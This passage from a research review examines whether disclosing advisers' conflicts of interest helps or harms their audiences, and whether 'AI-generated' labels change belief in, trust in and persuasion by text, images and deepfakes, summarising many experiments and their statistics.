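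Some choosers may have picked B out of kindness, giving up a little so that a stranger would get a prize. If that were the whole explanation, disclosure would have told choosers of a chance to be generous, and nothing would have gone wrong. But Sah and colleagues point out that choosers in the first experiment liked their advisers slightly less after the disclosure and were less happy with their choice, which is not how people usually feel after a voluntary gift. In the fifth experiment, many also withdrew the favour as soon as the adviser was gone, although the adviser would still have gained from it. Generosity may well explain some of the 42% who chose B when alone after a disclosure. But the advisers in that experiment would learn the result later, by whether they received a $5 voucher, so even choosers who were alone may have felt some pressure from the advisers' expectations.

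Disclosure did not protect choosers even with the changes that reduced the pressure. In all four experiments that included a group whose adviser's conflict stayed hidden, choosers who learned of the conflict did worse than that group. Even when choosers decided after the adviser had left, disclosure raised the share picking B from 12% to 42%. In Experiment 4, the best form of notice was one the adviser knew nothing about, and 43% of choosers still picked B. That is about the same as the 42% who picked B without any notice in Experiment 1, where the prizes were similar.

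This partly reflects the design. Choosers in the first five experiments could see every prize, so learning about the adviser's motive told them nothing more about the lotteries. The disclosure could do little except create social pressure to follow the advice. A patient who cannot evaluate a treatment might gain enough from the information to outweigh that pressure. But the patient will probably see the same doctor again, which Sah and colleagues expect to make refusing harder.

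Many of the ferry passengers also said they worried about what a refusal would imply about the adviser. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments, three with medical scenarios and one with real money at stake, on the fear that turning down advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of bias. This fear could affect even someone who has no wish to help the adviser. A patient might accept a test from a doctor who part-owns the laboratory because, after the disclosure, refusing would sound like calling the doctor corrupt. Cain and Banker note that people comply less when they have another excuse for declining, such as wanting to talk to their family first.

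### When people discounted well

People came closest to the right answer when they had something to judge besides the adviser's motives. Mortgage customers chose well when they could compare clear costs, and worse when a notice about the broker's income drew attention away from those costs. An unbiased second adviser helped people judge the coin jars. Kesselheim's doctors could assess a trial's methods as well as its funder. They adjusted their judgments in a defensible direction and still distinguished good trials from bad ones.

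It also helped to put the notice in plain words where people would look, to have someone other than the adviser deliver it, and to let people decide in private. A hospital could apply this evidence cheaply by describing a surgeon's stake in a device company in a letter before the appointment, then letting the patient accept or refuse the operation later through a website. Sah and colleagues recommend giving people time to think and an impersonal way to say no.

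The peer reviewers had all of these advantages, and more expertise than most patients or borrowers. An email from the journal told them about the conflicts, they judged the papers alone, and they owed the anonymous authors nothing. They still did not adjust their ratings, apparently because they did not know how much to adjust for a given conflict. John and colleagues suggest that editors could send papers with serious conflicts to an additional reviewer or an expert in research methods. They also mention a proposal to weigh five factors when judging a conflict, including whether safeguards such as trial registration were in place, but say that researchers should first test whether those factors predict bias.

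## Does disclosure make advisers more biased or more careful?

In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest exaggerated more. A direct replication of the house-price study found the same effect, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the advisers could not refuse the conflict, and nobody could penalise them for bad advice. Later researchers changed these conditions to see whether the bias still rose.

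### An audience that can walk away or demand a fine

The coin-jar audience could earn money only by estimating. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave the audience more power. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The investor had 100 points, worth $10, and chose how many to put into a risky asset. The investor also predicted a hidden number between 1 and 100. If the prediction was within 10 of that number, the points in the asset doubled. Otherwise, they were halved.

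The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so the honest suggestion was 38, the middle of that range. But the adviser earned a bonus of 40% of the number the investor predicted, provided the investor invested something in the asset. A suspicious investor could therefore cancel the bonus by investing nothing.

In some sessions, investors could also ask the experimenters to fine the adviser 25 points if the suggestion was more than 10 away from the truth. They had to decide before learning the result. If the investment lost money, the request cost them 10 points, and they got nothing back. Each pair played only once, so a purely selfish investor would never have asked.

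| | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, average distance from 38: no fines | 20 | 15 |
| Advice, average distance from 38: fines available | 20 | 10 |
| Investor's prediction, average error: no fines | 22 | 22 |
| Investor's prediction, average error: fines available | 23 | 14 |
| Investor's earnings: no fines | $9.30 | $11.20 |
| Investor's earnings: fines available | $10.20 | $13.40 |

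Without fines, disclosure did not make advice worse. The drop from 20 to 15 could be chance, since the published means and spreads are compatible with anything from a drop of 15 to a rise of 5. Church and Kuang think advisers held back because they needed to look credible enough for people to invest. Advisers had some reason to worry. When fines were unavailable, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict put nothing into the asset, compared with none when the conflict was hidden.

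Fines made no difference on their own, but advice was significantly better when the experimenters combined them with disclosure. Church and Kuang explain this by saying that investors who know about the adviser's incentive will pay to punish bad advice, and that advisers expect this. The investors' choices don't fit this explanation very well. Only 15% of those who knew about the conflict asked for a fine, compared with 29% of those who did not, though that difference could be due to chance. An adviser facing a 15% risk of losing 25 points loses less than 4 on average, but gains 8 by persuading an investor to predict 58 instead of 38. So advisers seem to have overestimated the threat, and they might have stopped worrying about it if they had played more than once.

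### Reputation helps when the audience can spot bad advice

Real advisers usually have more than one client, and clients talk to each other. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the coin-jar result but found that the extra bias shrank or reversed as advisers gained experience and built reputations. They also observed that reputations could form more easily when a conflict was not disclosed. An earlier version, *Disclosing Conflict of Interest*, presented the study as a test of whether auditors stay independent.

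Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found almost the opposite. In each round, two advisers looked at photographs of two jars of coins, A and B, and estimated the value of each. Two clients each picked an adviser after seeing the advisers' average star ratings, then read that adviser's estimates and chose a jar. Clients then learned what their jar was worth, received an estimate of the other jar's value that could be off by up to $2, and gave the adviser one to five stars. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who picked them and another 50 cents if that client chose jar A. In half the sessions, clients were told about the 50-cent bonus.

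Deck and Tracy used the same photograph sometimes as jar A and sometimes as jar B, so they could compare an adviser's estimates of identical coins with and without the bonus. When clients did not know about the bonus, advisers valued a jar 11 cents lower as jar A than as jar B, a difference indistinguishable from zero. When clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued a jar 52 cents higher as jar A.

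Ratings mattered to the advisers' income, because having one more star than a rival raised an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points. Competition for clients was apparently enough to keep advice honest while the bonus was secret, but disclosure weakened this effect.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only 36 people acted as advisers, and each gave dozens of estimates. After allowing for the similarity among each person's estimates, the p-value for the 52-cent tilt rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The more important figure is the gap between the tilt with disclosure and the tilt without it. It is 63 cents, or roughly 1.7 standard errors by the published figures, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

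Advisers whose bonus was disclosed estimated the other jar about 50 cents lower than advisers whose bonus was secret, but they did not estimate the bonus jar any higher. Clients learned exactly what their chosen jar was worth, so they could catch an adviser who had oversold it, but they got only a rough idea of the value of the jar they had turned down. In a later version of the paper, Deck and Tracy (2021) describe the bias as difficult for clients to detect. Clients gave nearly the same average rating with disclosure (3.40 stars) as without it (3.49).

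Most of the harm seems to have come from how clients responded to the disclosure. Given the same pair of estimates, clients were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose jar A when they knew it earned the adviser a bonus. The tilt in the advice would have moved them by only about 4 points. The clients' response resembles that in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's lottery experiments, where clients felt pressure to do the adviser a favour, although the clients here never had to face their adviser.

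Koch and Schmidt's advisers had much less opportunity to hide bias. According to Cain and Banker, the experimenters told the advisers a very narrow range for the true value, and feedback after a round often showed the audience that a suggestion had fallen outside it. Together, the two experiments suggest that reputation restrains advisers only from bias that the audience can eventually see. A car buyer will find out if the recommended car keeps breaking down, but a patient who takes a sponsor's statin will rarely find out how well the rival drug would have worked.

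### Separating conscience from strategy

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations for the extra bias, moral licensing and strategic exaggeration, which are hard to distinguish using the advice alone. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) separated them in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* by asking advisers what they expected the audience to do.

In their game, an adviser told another player, the audience, which of two options would earn the audience more, and could lie. In the low-stakes version, one option paid the adviser €8 and the audience €3, while the other paid them €6 each. In the high-stakes version, one option paid the adviser €15 and the audience €5, while the other paid the adviser €5 and the audience €15. Without disclosure, only the adviser knew these amounts. With disclosure, the audience also saw what the adviser would earn from each option, but not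 what they would earn themselves.

Ismayilov (2015), in *Essays on Promises, Trust and Disclosure*, sets out the reasoning. Call the option that pays the adviser more A. An adviser lies when

(p_A − p_B)(π_A − π_B) ≥ c

Here p_A is the chance that the audience chooses A after the adviser recommends A, and p_B is the chance that it chooses A even after the adviser recommends B. π_A and π_B are the adviser's earnings from the two options, and c is the moral cost of lying, expressed in money. Suppose an adviser in the high-stakes game thinks p_A is 75% and p_B is 25%. Lying then raises the adviser's expected earnings by half of the €10 difference between the two options, or €5, and the adviser will lie if c is no more than that.

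Strategic reactions to disclosure change the left side of the inequality, because the adviser expects the audience to respond differently. Moral licensing lowers c. So if licensing occurs, advisers should lie more often when the audience knows about their interest, even if they expect the same benefit from lying.

Among 170 students, the share of advisers who lied was 9 percentage points higher with disclosure at low stakes and 2 points higher at high stakes, but neither difference was close to statistically significant. After accounting for the expected benefit of lying, the estimated effect of disclosure was almost exactly zero. But the margin of error was about 18 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate licensing effect.

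Advisers also had little strategic reason to change. They expected the audience to follow self-interested advice about as often with disclosure as without it, and they were roughly right. At low stakes, 68% followed such advice with disclosure and 78% without. At high stakes, 74% followed it with disclosure and 72% without.

Two features of this game may have weakened any licensing. First, advisers had to choose between the truth and an outright lie, whereas coin-jar advisers could exaggerate by a few dollars and still feel fairly honest. Second, the disclosure revealed the adviser's earnings but not that they conflicted with the audience's, so advisers had less excuse to think the audience had been warned.

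In another version, the audience could choose whether to see the adviser's interests. Commercial insurance customers in Britain have a similar right to learn an intermediary's commission if they ask. Ismayilov and Potters expected advisers to take the request as a sign of mistrust and feel freer to deceive, but the advisers did not. The audience asked in 55 of 72 cases and almost always followed the advice in the other 17, which suggests that disclosure on request is least useful to the people who trust advisers most.

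### Conflicts that advisers can refuse

None of these advisers could avoid their conflict of interest. Disclosure worked much better in a version of the dots game where advisers could decline the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found that advice there overshot the true number of dots by an average of 62 when the adviser's choice was private and by 8 when the adviser had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of the audience that guessed within 10 dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%, and average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

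They repeated this with 248 university alumni as advisers and added a group who could choose whether to disclose:

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average overshoot of all advice (dots) | 57 | 23 | 32 |
| Average overshoot among advisers who accepted | 144 | 146 | 136 |
| Audience within 10 dots of the truth | 30% | 51% | 52% |
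| Audience's average earnings | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

Advisers who accepted the conflict were about equally biased in all three groups, and the improvement came almost entirely from fewer people accepting it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that licensing may not occur when people choose their conflict, since they can no longer tell themselves that it was forced on them. But disclosure did not make these advisers more honest either, so it offers little protection to someone whose adviser has accepted a conflict.

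In the first of these experiments, advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it ($1.79 versus $3.33), so they did not refuse simply to earn more. Of those who refused, 74% gave an ethical reason.

Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, perhaps because the experimenters told the audience when an adviser chose not to disclose. All 65 advisers who had refused the conflict said so, and 11 of the 20 who had accepted it disclosed that too. Outside the experiment, nobody tells a broker's clients when the broker has declined to disclose.

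*An offer you can refuse* (Kartal and Tremewan, 2016) tested a more realistic conflict, in which a third party offers money to an adviser who knows which of two policies is right for the decision maker. An adviser who accepts must recommend the third party's preferred policy. That policy is sometimes the right one, so accepting is not always dishonest.

Their model predicts that without disclosure, advisers always take the money and their recommendations are worthless. With disclosure, the two main possibilities are that advisers carry on as before or that they refuse the money because they expect decision makers to reject paid advice. The second, honest outcome depends on the same suspicion of funded experts that critics of disclosure consider unfair.

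In the experiment, compulsory disclosure led to better decisions when the third party's policy was the wrong one and did no harm when it was the right one. The evidence for voluntary disclosure was much weaker. The benefits also faded over the rounds. Many decision makers distrusted paid advice, but most did not, and advisers learned that taking the money hurt them less than they had feared. Deterrence may therefore not last unless the audience is sceptical.

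### Reminding clinicians that patients come first

Disclosure could also make advisers more careful by reminding them of their professional duties. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) argues that this happens in medicine, where the norm is to put the patient first. A doctor who has to mention a consulting fee may think about what a good doctor would recommend, and so give less biased advice than one who doesn't mention the fee.

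Cain and Banker object that some of Sah's experiments changed both the setting and whether advisers had an excuse for biased advice. The experimenters told the medical advisers outright that one treatment was better for the patient, so anyone who recommended the other was plainly lying, while advisers in the financial versions could have believed their own advice. Either change might therefore explain why the two groups behaved differently.

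Sah also ran versions in which neither group had an excuse. Cain and Banker accept that disclosure reduced deliberate lying in these versions when medical norms applied. That reduction would still be useful, since some doctors knowingly recommend the worse option.

### Doctors' payments and insurance commissions

Evidence from outside the laboratory partly supports deterrence, but it also shows how people get around a notice. Deck and Tracy summarise research by Guo and Sriram, which found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. If payments had only tempted doctors to choose brands over generics, honest prescribing should have shifted patients towards generics. A fall in both means that doctors prescribed less overall, which helps patients who didn't need the drugs and harms those who did.

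Sah and Loewenstein note that drug companies' marketing spending in Washington, DC, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010, when companies had to disclose it. They acknowledge that the companies, rather than the doctors, may have made this change. A decline in one city is also weak evidence unless spending held up in places without the rule.

They argue that disclosure adjusts itself to the size of a gift, because a larger gift is more tempting but also more embarrassing to admit. The payment records don't support this. According to Deck and Tracy, the federal law on industry payments had little effect on the average amount and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Perhaps doctors don't think a free lunch is worth being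 listed in a public register, while those already listed lose little by taking more. Disclosure may therefore leave most patients with a less conflicted doctor and a few with a more conflicted one.

Advisers can also switch to recommending products whose commissions they do not have to disclose. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), the economists Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies that paid them high commissions. When a new rule made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, they switched to recommending other high-commission policies that the rule did not cover.

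The agents evidently disliked revealing their commissions, so the disclosure rule did deter them, but only from selling the policy it covered. They still pursued commissions on other policies. A rule covering every policy would have prevented them from avoiding disclosure this way.

### Were the advisers lying or mistaken?

Cain and Banker object that experiments favourable to disclosure make lying unrealistically obvious, and this criticism fits Church and Kuang's experiment well. If an investor had asked for a fine and lost money, an adviser who had made a bad suggestion was certain to be fined, because the experimenters knew the right answer. Patients can rarely be that certain that a doctor's advice was bad. Cain and Banker give the example of doctors who took money from opioid makers and overprescribed the drugs. Many of these doctors plausibly believed that their patients needed the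 pain relief, and no feedback after one prescription would have proved them wrong.

Church and Kuang concede that the threat of a fine would be weaker if bad advice might be due to bad luck. This objection limits how far their results, Koch and Schmidt's, and Sah's apply to fields such as medicine. Deck and Tracy's experiment supports the objection, since their clients could not easily expose a biased estimate and disclosure seemed to increase bias.

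The coin-jar advisers also exaggerated on purpose, so none of the experiments on either side shows how disclosure affects an adviser who fully believes their own biased advice. It may have no effect, since that adviser sees no misconduct to excuse or correct.

An adviser's ability to claim an honest mistake is not the whole explanation either. Advisers in the dots game knew the exact number, so every inflated figure was a lie, yet disclosure still made their advice much worse when they could not refuse the conflict of interest. The audience could not check the advice or punish the adviser. So whether the audience can find out and respond seems to matter more than whether the adviser is lying.

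The objection is weakest against the evidence on refusing conflicts of interest, because advisers turn down a fee deliberately, even when the bias that the fee would have caused is unconscious.

### The conditions compared

Most rows of this table are based on one or two experiments, usually with students and small stakes, so the pattern across rows is more reliable than any single result.

| Conditions | Evidence | What disclosure did to the adviser's bias |
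|---|---|---|
| Conflict imposed; no penalty for bad advice | Coin jars, house prices, and the first dots game of Sah and Loewenstein | Rose |
| Conflict imposed; advisers compete on ratings, but clients cannot easily check the advice | Deck and Tracy | Probably rose |
| Conflict imposed; repeated rounds expose false advice | Koch and Schmidt | Rose at first, then the effect shrank or reversed |
| Conflict imposed; a choice between truth and an outright lie | Ismayilov and Potters | No clear change |
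| Conflict imposed; audience can decline to invest | Church and Kuang | No clear change |
| The same, and audience can also have the adviser fined | Church and Kuang | Fell |
| Strong professional norm of putting patients first; lies are plain | Sah's experiments, as Cain and Banker describe them | Fell |
| Adviser can refuse the conflict | Sah and Loewenstein; Kartal and Tremewan | Fell, because fewer advisers accepted; the gain faded over time in the second study |
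| Disclosure covers only some products | Insurance agents in India | Moved to products outside the rule |
| Public register of payments to doctors | Research that Deck and Tracy summarise | Not measured directly; small payments fell and large ones rose |

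## Does an "AI-generated" label change what people believe?

The persuasion knowledge model gives little reason to expect an AI-use label to make an argument less convincing. In the experiment that tests this most directly, the label made no clear difference.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the message came from an expert AI model trained in US policy, others were told that a policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author.

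Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, it rose 0.11 points more than with no label and 1.04 points less than with the human label. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so people had not overlooked the labels.

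### What a null result can show

The confidence intervals show how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Compared with no label, the 95% interval for the AI label runs from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more, so the label probably reduced the message's influence by no more than about 18%. Compared with the human label, the interval extends to a loss of 2.89 points, or about 30%. Gallegos and colleagues designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between the AI and human labels, and the data make a gap that large unlikely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out effects above 3.7 points for an AI-identity notice in a live chat.

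The comparison with no label matters most for policy, because without a labelling law most AI-written text would name no author. But 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI wrote the message, and another 39% thought a human had. This suggests that nearly a third of the people who saw the AI label learned nothing new from it, which would shrink any effect. The comparison with the human label is a better test of whether people care who wrote an argument, and its result is compatible with a modest preference for human authors. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and narrowly missed significance. That exclusion removed about twice as many people from the human-label group as from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable. There was also some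 evidence that older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

The experiment doesn't show how other labels or messages would affect readers. Its label, "Expert AI model", was flattering, and the word "expert" may have offset any distrust of "AI". Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people had firm views on and corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so there was little for a label to protect readers from. The result shows that the label did not weaken persuasion, but it provides little evidence about whether labels protect people from lies.

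Other researchers have found that labels do weaken messages. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, reports that in studies by Ji and Zhang, an "AI-written" label made AI-written corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

### Labels that lower ratings

Most earlier experiments measured what people thought of a text, and many found that an AI label lowered their opinion of it. In the best-known, published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attributed this to readers' assumption that an AI had produced the whole story unsupervised. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon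 found that readers trusted articles less when a label attributed them to AI, even though they judged the articles no less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources reduced this loss of trust.

Several other experiments from those years found no effect on credibility or quality. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, suspected that the results differed partly because of volunteer samples, which can differ from the public and from each other. They showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For half the sample, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small icon.

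The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about basic income. It hardly changed support for the policy or general worry about misinformation. But everyone in the experiment read some version of the article, so the results cannot show whether the article persuaded anyone, and there may have been no influence for the label to remove.

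The accuracy penalty was much smaller among people who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the technology or were not sure. They think part of the penalty came from unfamiliarity. If so, it may have shrunk since.

The amount of detail in the notice also matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Some saw a one-line notice of AI use. Others saw a paragraph listing the stages at which the outlet had used AI, with an assurance that a human editor had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

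| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

In the study by Prajod and colleagues, the detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles and seemed to put people off subscribing, though the overall fall in subscriptions could be chance. The one-line notice had neither effect. Yet 22 of the 34 people in the analysis said they preferred the detailed version. Everyone read articles without a notice first, so fatigue or growing suspicion could have affected the later sessions, but this would not explain the difference between the two notices because both groups followed the same order. The sample is very small, and it excludes six further people who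 missed or skipped a notice despite instructions to read it.

The last row is the most encouraging. People shown either notice checked sources more often, as a label should make them do. In interviews, though, more of them cited interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking.

Readers also penalise writing they think is AI-generated when there is no label. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research summaries to 69 people with training in machine learning. The participants could not reliably tell which summaries an AI had written, but their guesses influenced how clear and credible they found each one. A correct label would at least direct this penalty at texts an AI did write.

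*Label Over Logic?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the logic of the same online comments, some of which contained fallacies, with labels saying that a human, an AI or both had written them. People rated the comments most favourably when the label said a human wrote them, although who wrote a comment doesn't affect whether its logic is sound.

### How ratings can fall while persuasion does not

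A reader can think less of a source and still accept its argument. For example, a reader can weigh the reasons in a message about student-athletes, such as how much money colleges make from their games, without trusting the author. The label has a direct bearing on whether people rate the message as accurate or trustworthy, because those questions prompt them to consider where the text came from, but not on whether they think colleges should pay athletes. Gallegos and colleagues cite research on political messages which found that people's ratings of a message's quality did not necessarily match how much it changed their views.

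Someone who has opposed higher welfare spending for years is also unlikely to change their mind about basic income because of one news story, labeled or not. The ratings may have fallen partly because readers disapproved of whoever used the AI, and that disapproval need not make the text less convincing.

Another explanation is that the effects are small. If a label cut a message's influence by a tenth, a message that would have moved people by 9.74 points would move them by 8.77, and an experiment with 1,601 people would usually miss the difference. A label that lowers perceived accuracy by 4% of the scale could therefore also make a message less persuasive without anyone having detected it.

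If labels lower ratings but leave persuasion unchanged, they mostly hurt honest publishers. A newspaper depends on readers' trust and subscriptions, so lower ratings hurt it. A propagandist trying to shift opinion on a policy may lose very little, because propaganda can work even if readers never come back.

### Correct and false science posts

*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, *Journal of Science Communication*, 2026) found in an experiment that an AI label made people believe correct science posts less and false ones more. A general loss of trust would do some good if it mainly affected false content, but here the label reduced trust in correct content instead.

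Researchers recruited 433 people in China in the spring of 2024 and had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were correct, based on articles from an official site that debunks rumours, and four repeated the rumours. The survey software randomly showed each post with or without a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts were wrong and rated each one's reliability on a five-point scale.

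Correct posts scored 0.21 points lower with the label than without it. Lin and Zhang report that false posts scored higher with the label, and their coefficients imply a rise of about 0.7 points. Together, these changes would narrow the gap between correct and false posts by about 0.9 points, a large loss on a scale that spans only four points. People who disliked AI marked correct posts down further. On food safety, the label still raised these people's belief in false posts, but by less than it did for others.

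Lin and Zhang suggest that the label makes false claims that sound factual more believable because people think of machines as objective, and makes correct posts less believable because people also think of machines as cold and poor at explaining. They add that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones. They acknowledge that this is speculation, because the experiment did not measure any of these beliefs. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of themselves, which would pull high and low ratings towards the middle. This would explain the direction of both changes, but not why ratings of false posts moved more than three times as far as ratings of correct ones.

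Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same posts and label. Lin and Zhang call the pattern new and ask for tests on other topics and in other countries. They used only eight posts on two topics, and chose false posts that people in a pilot study already found hard to believe. A label might have less effect on a falsehood that was convincing to begin with.

The closest test used images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half included both AI-generated images and photographs taken by people. A control group saw no labels. The other groups saw an "AI-Generated" label on the AI images, although for some participants the experimenters deliberately made a few labeling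 mistakes.

Labels lowered belief in true claims that came with AI images, as in Lin and Zhang's experiment, but they also lowered belief in false ones. People correctly rejected these false claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not. Höltervennhoff and colleagues concluded that people used the label as a sign that the claim was false, without looking harder at the claim itself. Over all 24 posts, people in the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

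Altay and Gilardi's experiment with headlines also found that AI labels lowered belief in both true and false items. There is therefore good evidence that the labels reduce belief in true content, but only one experiment found that they raise belief in false content. The studies with opposite results on false content differ in language, country, and whether they tested texts or pictures, so each result could hold in its own setting.

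### Images: how someone made it, or whether it misleads

A label on an image can describe how the image was made, as "AI-generated" does, or the harm it might do, as "misleading" does. An AI-generated image need not be misleading, such as a painting of a dragon, and a genuine photograph may mislead many people if its caption is false.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers had found misleading, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said whether they would share the post, worked on an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

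In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "Manipulated" by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. Of the differences between labels, only the one between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant. The "AI-Generated" label had no measurable effect on whether people said they would share the post, while "Manipulated" and "False" reduced it. In the second experiment, a label stating that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which is still fairly small by the usual convention.

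People therefore believed the pictures less but were about as willing to pass them on, perhaps because they may share a picture for being funny. This limits how much a process label can do to stop a false image that spreads through people who don't believe it. However, willingness to share in a survey is only a rough guide to behaviour. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content, cites other studies in which engagement with labelled content declined.

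Participants said the AI label helped them understand how an image was made, which is its purpose. They also said it helped them judge whether the content was true, although the label contained no information about that. In these experiments, people who inferred from the label that an image was misleading were always right, because every image was misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues therefore could not measure the downside of making the same inference about harmless or accurate images, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues later found that there was one.

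A harm label avoids that problem because it can be left off accurate images. But someone has to check the claim before attaching the label, which takes time and invites disputes, whereas software that generates an image can automatically record that it did so. This may be one reason most of the new laws require process labels.

### Deepfakes that people know are fake

A deepfake can still influence people who were warned beforehand that it was fake, so vague wording may not be the only reason "AI-generated" labels have weak effects. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports this result from three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral offence, and some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

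*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two later experiments that used a fake video of a witness making an accusation. A specific warning made people consider the video less reliable and more likely to be fake, but only partly reduced its effect on how guilty they thought the accused was. Giving people reasons to doubt the witness as well did not make the warning work better. In one experiment, the warning reduced judgements of guilt more when the witness seemed highly credible, perhaps because the video then had more influence to reduce.

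A faked video is no evidence of guilt, so people who know it is fake should judge the accused as people who never saw it would. Any remaining difference between the two groups is the error |b − d|, where b is the video's effect and d is the warning's effect. The warning made people discount the video more, but not enough to eliminate the error.

People may not fully discount a confession video they know is fake, because a vivid confession is hard to put out of mind and because knowing that the video is fake does not give them another account of what happened. Some may also reason that nobody would bother to fake a confession by an innocent person, which could make even a fake weak evidence of guilt. The problem may not be specific to labels, since psychologists have long found that people go on using information after learning that it is wrong, including when ordinary news reports are retracted.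 A warning that removes some of the video's influence is still better than no warning, provided that people do not take it as permission to watch uncritically.

### When "AI" is useful information

A label should change a person's mind only if learning that AI made something changes the chance that the claim is true. Suppose that 20% of health posts are false, whether people or AI systems write them. A reader who learns that AI wrote a particular post should still put the chance that it is false at 20%, and any doubt that the label adds is a mistake. Now suppose that 5% of genuine news photographs accompany false claims, while 80% of AI images posing as news photographs do. The same label should then change the reader's mind a great deal. (All these percentages are invented.)

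An "AI-generated" label is therefore most informative when people are relying on something as a record of an event. A photograph of a politician in handcuffs is persuasive because a camera seems to have captured the arrest. Once people know that AI generated the picture, it gives them no reason to believe the arrest happened. The same holds for impersonation. If a voice on the phone sounds like a woman's daughter asking for money, her only reason to send it is that she thinks the caller is her daughter, and she loses that reason when she learns the voice is AI-generated.

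The accuracy of an argument or explanation, however, doesn't depend on who wrote it. A reader can check a post on washing vegetables against other sources. An AI label is a reason to check, because the post may contain the kinds of mistake AI systems make, but human authors make mistakes too. GPT-4 wrote all eight of Lin and Zhang's posts, including the four correct ones, so the word "AI" could not have shown readers which posts were correct.

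Even on an image, an "AI" label should only make people ignore the image and judge the claim as they would have without it. In the deepfake experiments, people only partly did this and still treated a fake as evidence. When true claims came with AI images, Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants went too far and treated the image as evidence against the claim.

The second mistake may be less serious outside the laboratory. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found too few suitable posts on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions so that half the AI images in that experiment came with true claims. Fact-checking sites focus on false claims, so this shortage does not show how rare AI images with true claims are elsewhere. But if most realistic AI images of news events do accompany false claims, treating "AI" as a warning sign makes sense for those images. It will make less sense as more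 news outlets and charities use AI for ordinary illustrations.

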